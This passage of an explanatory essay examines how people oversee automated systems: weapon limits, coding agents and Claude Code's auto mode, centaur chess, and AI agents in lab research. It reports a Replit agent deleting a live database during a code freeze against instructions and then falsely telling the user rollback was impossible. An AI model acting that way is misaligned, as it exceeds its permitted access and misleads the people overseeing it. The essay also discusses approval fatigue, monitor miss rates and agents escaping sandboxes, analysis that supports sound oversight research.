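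Even where nobody can approve each shot, people can decide where and when the weapon operates and what it may attack. This can matter a lot, judging by the Patriot figures. The two shootdowns over Iraq killed three airmen in two weeks. They happened in 41,000 sorties, or about one for every 20,000 friendly flights. If a ship in the open ocean switched on a system with the same error rate while 50 friendly aircraft flew past, the chance of shooting one down would be about 1 in 400. Error rates will vary from place to place, but commanders can greatly reduce the danger by using automatic fire only where there are few friendly or civilian aircraft.

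This kind of control has a serious weakness, because circumstances can change after the commander decides. A road that carried only military vehicles in the morning may be full of refugees by the afternoon. Short time limits and small areas reduce the risk, but they make the weapon less useful, so commanders under pressure will want to extend them. Limits work better for targets such as missiles, which a sensor can distinguish fairly reliably, than for people, whose status as fighters may depend on facts that no sensor can detect.

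Commanders also need to know how often a weapon makes mistakes, and the Pentagon may not be collecting that information reliably. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

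## Coding agents and the move from approvals to limits

An AI coding agent can request approvals faster than any developer can examine them. The targeting officer faces the same problem with lives at stake, but developers can undo most mistakes in code, so software companies have been freer than armies to experiment. Some now ask people to approve far fewer actions and instead limit what the agent can reach, change or spend.

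### What an agent does and when it asks

Suppose a developer tells an agent to find out why some customers' invoices show the wrong date. The agent searches the code, reads the relevant files, edits two of them, runs the project's tests, corrects an edit that made a test fail, and runs the tests again. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the main code. The agent has taken perhaps a dozen actions in response to one sentence from the developer.

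Anthropic has published more than most companies about how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code originally requested approval for every file it wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Developers who kept this setting were in the loop at each step and couldn't leave a long task to run. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the riskier actions, and in August it began making this the default. The table applies the rules in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and later updates to some typical steps.

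| Step | Original default | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read the code | Runs | Runs |
| Edit files inside the project | Asks the developer | Runs |
| Run the tests or another command | Asks the developer | Second model checks |
| Change files outside the project | Asks the developer | Second model checks |
| Send private code or passwords to an outside site | Asks the developer | Second model should always block |

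Reading changes nothing, and version control records every change to the code, so developers can inspect and reverse edits inside the project. In auto mode, the developer is mostly on the loop, because the agent continues unless the check or the developer stops it. Whoever must approve the pull request is in the loop for the finished change.

### How to read a 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in an earlier post. Anthropic suspects that many users click "approve" by reflex, a habit known as approval fatigue. That may be right, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if the agent rarely attempted anything harmful. The share of harmful requests that people refuse is the more important figure.

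Take 1,000 requests, 10 of which would do harm. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The table compares three imperfect ones.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Share approved | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer (invented) | 9 | 21 | 97% | 1 |
| Developer as observant as Anthropic's testers | 1.4 | 28.6 | 97% | 8.6 |
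| Automatic check | 8.9 | 4 | 98.7% | 1.1 |

Both developers approve 97% of requests, but the careful one lets through one harmful action and the other lets through eight or nine. The check approves more requests than either developer and stops nearly as much harm as the careful one.

The catch rates in the last two rows come from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The check's rate of needless blocks, 0.4%, comes from an earlier test on the everyday work of Anthropic's staff. The figure of 10 harmful requests in 1,000 is invented, and the real rate is probably lower.

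This experiment is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97% figure. It probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption.

Its evidence from real use is weaker because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

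Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Adding human approval to the check would have helped very little. People refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the check's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. The same kind of overlap in errors limits the performance of doctors paired with machines.

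Users are far more critical of plans than of single commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This shows that they are making choices, though not that they reject the right plans. A plan concerns what the developer wants, which the developer knows better than the agent does, whereas judging a single command means working out its side effects, often in the middle of another task.

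Developers also choose to give up step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in when necessary.

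The figures fit that reading but don't show that users monitor agents effectively. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop something harmful. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

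### Limits in place of approvals

The technology writer Timothy B. Lee also grew tired of approving commands. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, he writes that he often didn't understand the commands Claude Code proposed or the reasons for them, and gave it blanket permission for many common ones. He argues that companies have better options, because they already know how to supervise employees they can't watch all day.

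One option is to give a worker access only to what the job requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. It is hard to apply strictly to employees because their tasks vary from week to week. With agents, a company can start a fresh copy for each task and give it only the files for that task. An agent fixing invoice dates needs the invoicing code and some made-up invoices, but not customers' real ones.

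A company can also run each copy in an isolated workspace, or sandbox, such as a separate virtual computer. The developer lets the agent finish, looks at the result, and deletes the workspace if the result is bad. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and Anthropic notes that tasks that need the internet or other machines break the isolation. One of Lee's readers objected that a sandbox works only if the agent isn't capable enough to break out of it. This is a serious limitation, because a sandbox that contained last year's agent may not contain this year's.

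Fewer actions need a person's approval beforehand when most can be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each check takes two minutes, a person would need about 33 hours to check 1,000 actions, but only 16 minutes to check the eight irreversible ones. The time saved depends on identifying those eight correctly. Anthropic used its own model to estimate the 0.8% figure, with limited context for each action.

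A spending limit stops an agent that repeats a failed step all night or starts expensive jobs nobody wanted, even when nobody is watching. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set no such limits. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company may well have considered this good value, since $856 is small compared with a developer's salary, but a budget would have given someone a reason to check.

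Automatic checks are a form of deferral. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The check is most likely to need human input when the user's wishes are unclear. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the branches on their own machine, not those shared with colleagues. The user can clarify this in seconds, whereas the check has to infer it from the conversation.

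Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions at once. But when the agent reviews other people's pull requests for him, he goes back to checking each one.

### Propose, review, execute

Lee observes that when organisations make high-stakes decisions, someone usually writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. In his main example, an AI system might produce a perfect blueprint for a factory in five minutes, but construction would still take months, so a week of review would barely delay the opening. Seeing the blueprint might also remind the chief executive of an important requirement she had forgotten to mention.

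In software, the proposal can be a plan or a pull request, and carrying it out means releasing the change to users. Automated tests check the proposed code, then an experienced developer accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Lee's argument about timing is weaker here, because a release can take minutes, so a week of review may cause most of the delay. But companies can slow the release by giving the new version to 1% of users first. If a faulty change corrupts the invoice of every customer who receives it, a company with 100,000 customers then has 1,000 invoices to repair instead of 100,000.

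### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

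The instructions therefore put a person in the loop, but the agent could still delete the data without him. The freeze and the approval rule worked only if the agent followed them. Without access to the live database, the agent could not have deleted the data even if it ignored them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had been working in development and should never have been able to delete live data. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which he said would "prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware reported. It also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and started work on a planning-only mode that would let users discuss changes without risking their code. These measures restricted the agent's access, made its changes easier to reverse and separated planning from execution, without requiring Lemkin to approve more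 requests.

Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had wrongly told him that rolling back to an earlier version was impossible. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. A recovery system is much less useful if users have to rely on the agent that caused the damage to tell them whether the system works.

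Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, although Masad confirmed the deletion. Several news reports repeated a line from the agent's output that it had "panicked", but a language model's description of its own behaviour is poor evidence of what caused that behaviour.

### More code than reviewers can read

If an agent works within limits and a person reviews only the finished change, that review becomes more important. Agents also increase the number of changes to review. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (changes accepted into the main code) per engineer within a year.

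By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Not all of this increase was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate is that adopting AI tools multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

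The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company moved much of the work to automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI tool | 19% | 84% |

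The total amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. People commented on roughly 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

Lee expected programmers to spend more time on code review once agents took over routine coding. At this company, the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of those carefully before approving them, but neither this count nor the 97% approval rate measures how many mistakes they would have caught.

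The quality measures didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. Automated reviewers may have caught the errors people used to catch, or people may not have been catching many. The harm may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out some loss, because their measures could miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company could learn more by sending a random sample of pull requests for thorough human review and counting the serious errors the automated reviewers missed.

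AI-written changes at the company were about as likely to receive human review as the same developer's other changes in the same month. Results from public projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects, changes with traceable AI use typically had review rates about 8 percentage points lower than other changes. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few people who submit many changes may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with an agent closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these human-agent pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

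### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers' shortage of time is only part of the problem. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill that people need to supervise them. They also point out that a developer using an agent wants the task finished but is supposed to stop the agent when something looks wrong.

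They describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Companies often use people's approvals to evaluate or train their systems. A tired user may approve a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it. If the company counts that approval as a success, training may favour summaries that are even easier to approve without thinking. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't demonstrate it in a working product. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that approvals would be a poor training signal.

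Their proposed remedies fall into six groups. The evidence in the table comes from this and earlier sections.

| Remedy | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Helped lay people judge meals, but didn't help doctors and students classify heart sounds |
| Decision design | Users review a whole batch of work instead of each command | Users reject plans far more often than commands, but may not reject the right ones |
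| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants known errors | Detects inattention, but may not cure it |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI | 20 hours of AI training didn't protect physicians from wrong advice |
| Workload and scheduling | Users take breaks and rotate between tasks | Refusals of dangerous commands are rarer later in long sessions |
| Role design | The overseer doesn't benefit from approving the output | No direct test with agents |

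None of this shows that the remedies work for people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues took most of them from research on other kinds of automation, proposed a few of their own, and called for studies to evaluate them. Breaks, for example, may achieve little. Even if a break fully restored a tester's attention, the refusal rate would presumably return only to its early level of about 17%, so about five out of six dangerous commands would still get through.

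Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for users to settle into good habits. The first argument is persuasive, but the second is harder to assess, because a better agent may also make fewer mistakes, and much of the paper's evidence of mental decline comes from users' own reports and from early studies of other AI tools.

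Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic on some practical matters. Their remedies include limits on what an agent may do without approval and automatic checks before human review, both part of auto mode. It is less clear how auto mode affects the person who handles the exceptions. Someone who sees two requests a day may read both carefully, or may have lost track of the project by the second. A company could find out by randomly assigning developers to manual approval or auto mode for six months, then planting the same dangerous requests and faulty pull requests in both groups' work.

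## Chess players who direct stronger machines

Chess players have worked with computers since the 1990s, whereas developers have supervised coding agents for only a few years. Chess programs, known as engines, roughly matched the best humans in the 1990s and are now far stronger. Chess therefore offers the longest record of what a person can add as the machine improves.

In 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer. The following June, in León, Spain, he tried a new format against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. The players could test ideas on the engine but chose every move themselves, so they were in the loop. The match ended 3–3. Players later called these human-engine pairs "centaurs".

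Both sides in the León match had a person, so it couldn't show whether a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were more informative, because people, engines and teams of both could enter the same event.

### Two amateurs with three computers

Just before the last rounds of the first freestyle tournament, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, then used three ordinary home computers to beat a grandmaster in the final. Their American ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, while grandmasters are typically rated about 2500. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines,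 with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, had failed to reach the quarter-finals.

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They chose which lines the engines should search. For each move they picked candidates, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience or on agreement among the engines. Each player explored different candidates, and they compared the promising ones together.

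They also decided how long to search. In the decisive game, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they played the first 17 moves from Stephen's preparation and gained time on the clock. They later used that time to study which plans worked in the position.

Finally, the players decided which engine to trust. They mainly compared two, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, and knew how each tended to evaluate certain types of position. On move 23 against Dobrov, nearly every engine ranked a pawn move first, but the players moved their queen to force his onto a worse square. A few moves later, Fritz rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but the players won.

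Players who make these choices are directing compute on a small scale. An engine of that period could misjudge a position if something decisive happened just beyond the end of its search. Suppose an engine can search 16 turns ahead in the time available. If a player enters a promising line of six turns and starts the engine at the end of it, the search reaches 22 turns ahead on that line. If each extra turn of depth multiplies the work by 2.5, the engine would need about 244 times as much computing to search six turns deeper everywhere. A player can therefore make up for a much slower computer by picking the right line, but the search is wasted if the line is wrong.

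One tournament is weak evidence for this advantage. Cramton and Stephen beat Dobrov with one win and three draws, and they say they were probably losing a game in an earlier match. They were also not ordinary amateurs. Stephen had played hundreds of engine games to test the opening he used against Dobrov.

### Does ordinary chess skill help?

A larger study suggests that their low ratings mattered less than one would expect. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the results of 112 players between 2000 and 2017 in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. In engine tournaments, people select and tune an engine that then plays by itself, so they are over the loop.

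In ordinary chess, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and cut the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur chess, the same difference had no clear effect on wins, and its estimated effect on losses was only about 2 percentage points.

A player's past record in centaur chess was a better predictor of results. A record one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning a centaur game by about 8 percentage points. In engine tournaments, the same difference in record cut the chance of losing by about 8 points, though this estimate rests on just 122 games. Krakowski and his co-authors think the relevant skills include choosing an engine and tuning it to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. But they found no published explanation of exactly how people add value in engine tournaments, and players have good reason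 to keep their settings secret. Some of the apparent skill may have come from access to faster computers, which an engine's official rating doesn't fully capture.

The engines also made players' results more alike. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Centaurs made seriously bad moves about a sixth as often as players in ordinary chess.

This study is good evidence that playing chess well and using an engine well are different skills. It doesn't test whether centaurs beat engines, because centaurs in these tournaments played other centaurs.

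### A manager choosing between two players

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) isolated one part of directing stronger chess programs, knowing whose move to trust. They built a team from two programs. Maia had learned from human games and played like a strong amateur, and Leela had learned only by playing against itself. The team played any move that both programs recommended, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed.

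The researchers began with versions of Maia and Leela that were about equally strong, and tested several managers over 1,000 games against another engine. A win scored one point and a draw half a point.

| Who chose when the players disagreed | Score |
|---|---|
| No manager, Leela alone | 35% |
| No manager, Maia alone | 40% |
| Strong engine with a shallow search | 48% |
| Strong engine with a deeper search (best result) | 50% |
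| Program trained to choose between these two players | 54% |
| "Oracle" that simulated how the game would continue | 80% |

The strong engine would have scored 94% if it had played the games itself, but it was only a moderately good manager. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it overestimated the players. It approved moves that would have worked if it had played the rest of the game, but Maia and Leela couldn't follow them up. The trained manager saw only the position, not the recommended moves, and learned which player tended to do better in each kind of position. Cramton and Stephen claimed similar knowledge of their engines.

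The researchers then replaced Leela with three progressively stronger versions. The strong engine and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone with the first version, but not with the two strongest. The oracle still made large gains because Maia had the better move in a few important positions, but the other managers couldn't identify those positions.

The oracle probably makes the human-like player look more useful than it was. The oracle knew exactly how the opponent would reply, which no real manager does, and it might have gained just as much by choosing between two different engines. The experiment also involved no real people, who could have questioned an engine or explored a line more deeply. But it shows that a weaker partner can still contribute well past the point where anyone can tell when to listen to it.

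### Correspondence chess

People have the best chance to contribute in correspondence chess, where players can take days or weeks over a move and the rules allow engines. Jon Edwards won its 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes what he could still add before engines based on neural networks took over.

In one earlier game, the engines of the time favoured a move that kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame would be a draw, because his opponent could block the pawns permanently. He chose another move, which led to an endgame he could win, although the win was too many moves ahead for the engines to find.

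His account of the championship is much less encouraging. In one game he made a four-step plan to force an opponent's pawn down the board, and spent 37 moves achieving part of it. The next part would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, but the game still ended in a draw.

Edwards took the title with two wins and 14 draws, whereas Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in 1968 with 12 more wins than losses. One of Edwards's wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). The article reports only one normal decisive game among the 120 games that did not involve him.

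The 33rd final, which ended in 2025, had ten joint champions, according to *World Correspondence Chess Championship*. By late November 2023, all 55 finished games were draws, according to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum discussion started by Uski (2023). One forum member predicted that the only win would come from somebody miscopying an engine's move. Nine wins appeared the next month, after the three-time champion Aleksandr Dronov died, presumably because the organisers awarded his unfinished games to his opponents. If nearly all the other games were draws, the title may have depended on who still had a game in progress against him.

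Chess960 shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes prepared openings much less useful, but it hasn't reliably solved the problem. Its correspondence world cup had eight joint winners in 2023, though a seven-player final produced a single winner in June 2026 (KSzGK, *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final*, 2026).

Among the top players, differences in hardware may now affect results more than differences in judgement. Edwards mainly blames sanctions for the Russian team's poor result in a recent correspondence olympiad, saying they kept its players from obtaining high-performance computers. He may be right, but one team's result could have other causes.

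### When did human plus machine beat machine?

After the 2005 tournament, many people concluded that a person with an engine beats an engine alone. Krakowski and colleagues quote Kasparov's later statement that human strategy combined with a computer's tactics was "overwhelming".

This was probably true of the best teams in the mid-2000s. The strongest evidence is that they finished ahead of powerful machines in open competition, sometimes with much weaker hardware. In 2007, for example, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control entered the sixth freestyle tournament on its own. It came first among 112 participants in the qualifying event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007) but sixth in the ten-player final, which a human-led team won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

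But these tournaments never compared the same engine on the same computer with and without a person. Vasik Rajlich, who led the winning team in 2007, had written Rybka, one of the best engines of the time, so his team may have won partly because it had better software. A single final is also too short to rank ten strong entrants reliably, and Mission Control's two results, a week apart, show how much the order could change.

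By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others were finding it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs. In a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine finished first and the best centaur third. Kasparov still said that year that a centaur with the right operator could beat the top machines. In 2018 the writer James Bridle claimed the same of an average player with an average computer, though the tournament evidence no longer supported that version.

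The advantage seems to have disappeared from faster games by the mid-2010s. It lasted longer in correspondence chess, where Edwards was still winning through his own research in 2017 and thought such wins remained possible until about 2021. These dates are approximate because nobody ran a controlled comparison.

The opening section's calculation about reviewers helps explain the decline. If an engine makes a bad move only once in 500, a player who replaces 1% of its good moves with bad ones adds about 10 bad moves in 1,000 and can correct at most two. The player would do better to copy every move. A centaur can therefore keep up with an engine of any strength, but only if the human stops influencing the moves.

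The draws don't prove that people add nothing. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect partner couldn't win against an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. Engine tournaments deal with this by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions. A fairer test of what people can still add would use such positions to compare an engine alone with the same engine working with a person.

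### A goal that nobody disputes

Chess is an unusually favourable setting for machines because its goal is fixed and undisputed. A win is worth more than a draw and a draw more than a loss, so an engine can play itself millions of times and learn from the results. Bail decisions and cancer screening have no agreed score, because people disagree about how to weigh one kind of mistake against another. The decline of centaurs is therefore strong evidence about choosing how to reach an agreed goal, but much weaker evidence about decisions where people dispute the goal.

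Even in chess, people decide what kind of contest to hold. Perfect defence serves a player well, but tournament organisers and spectators find it dull. In 2023, the International Correspondence Chess Federation considered a new tiebreak rule that might encourage more competitive games. The federation's members would have to decide how much they mind draws, even if an engine helped predict how many the rule would prevent.

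## AI laboratories and who decides what the computers work on

At the 2005 freestyle chess tournament, Cramton and Stephen chose which lines their three home computers should search. Staff at AI laboratories make similar choices with far more computing power, but they have no agreed measure of success like winning a chess game. They increasingly share the work with AI agents, which now help build the next generation of AI systems.

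Two laboratories published detailed accounts of this in 2026, Anthropic in June (*When AI builds itself*) and OpenAI in September (*Research acceleration*). Both companies sell the agents they describe, and both chose what to measure and publish.

### Six steps in a research project

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would make fewer mistakes on long tasks if its training included more examples of people correcting themselves. She first chooses this question over others. She then designs an experiment, perhaps training one small model with the extra examples and one without, and gets compute for it. Someone writes the code, starts the training and fixes it when it crashes. When the results arrive, she judges whether the difference is real and worth pursuing. The company then decides whether to use the method in its next large model, and whether to release that model.

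| Step | Who does it now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | People | OpenAI says people set its priorities; Anthropic says its model Claude still falls well short at choosing goals |
| Design the experiment | People and agents | Agents designed every experiment in one Anthropic project |
| Allot compute | People | OpenAI restricted one class of models, and staff used the compute elsewhere |
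| Run the experiment | Agents, with people stepping in | OpenAI's agents run for more hours than its researchers work |
| Judge the result | Agents and people | Claude checks every code change at Anthropic; people at OpenAI judge which results to pursue |
| Scale or release | People | OpenAI has paused training and shelved a release |

AI agents are strongest when someone has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

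AI agents can also design experiments if people define success. In another Anthropic project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97% over 800 hours of combined running time. However, the agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

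When experiments are easy to run, choosing which questions to study matters more. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so somebody has to turn most of them down.

### What the companies' figures measure

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the staff worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured only running time. A researcher who runs three agents all day has a ratio of 3 even if they throw away the work of two.

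OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier helped identify the successful tasks. People therefore still contribute to many of the agents' successes, but the figure doesn't measure how much, because an intervention could be a correction that rescued the task or a minor clarification. It also excludes failed tasks, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail when nobody intervenes.

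High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This is weak evidence for the company's statement that people set priorities, because plans are short, and an agent can affect months of work with one sentence suggesting that a project be dropped. OpenAI could learn more by recording who first proposed each project and how often researchers rejected the agents' proposals.

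Anthropic's main figure, from September, is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which rates AI's part in a task from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). At level 3, "collaborates", the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

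So Claude can "lead" a task that people chose and must approve before it takes effect. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and that none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Approval may give people little influence, since many testers approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment with coding agents.

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss, but the exact figure is uncertain. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and the line between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely a person directed the work. Anthropic inferred this from internal records such as Slack messages and, according to its September post, used its own models to make the ratings.

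### Whether the model or the researcher picks the better next step

Much of a researcher's influence comes from small choices during a project, such as which possible cause of a crash to investigate next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could make these choices better. In real sessions from January to March 2026, Anthropic found moments where the researcher had taken a detour before returning to a productive path. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposed step was better than the one the researcher took.

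Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that the comparisons were made at "difficult junctures" but did not explain how Anthropic had picked those junctures.

The selection matters a great deal because Anthropic chose all 129 moments knowing that the researcher's step could be improved. The company acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. In a footnote, it reports the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

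The two results can be combined in a rough calculation. If a share q of a researcher's steps are detours and the rest are strong, the model's overall win rate is

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

which reaches 50% only when q is about 68%. If 30% of steps were detours, the model would win about a third of the time. This is only an illustration, since many steps are neither detours nor strong, and the 20% describes the models in general, not Mythos Preview alone.

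The grading probably favoured the models too. The judge had information showing that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but it had to guess where the model's step would have led because nobody tried it. It may also have rated reasoning like its own more highly. Both problems affected the older and the newer model, so the rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone. But with 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points. A better test would draw moments at random, carry out both suggestions, and have researchers compare the results without knowing which was which.

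A model that does well at detours could still give a researcher useful advice if she knew when she was about to take a detour. Doctors had the same difficulty knowing when to trust a machine over themselves.

### Code review as the bottleneck

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that human review of this code has become a bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

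1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 for coding and running experiments and 20 for people to review the work and make decisions. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. People's share of the time rises from 20% to 71%, although they do no more work. Even if the coding and experiments took no time, the project would still take 20 hours.

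This gives reviewers more control over the pace, but it gives the company a strong reason to automate their work. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. Engineers had missed all the bugs in that sample, so the estimate shows that Claude can add to human review, but not that it could replace it, because the sample contains none of the bugs that people caught.

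Reviewers may also lose their understanding of the work. One Anthropic employee hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two comments are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Bainbridge's warning about operators who fall out of practice.

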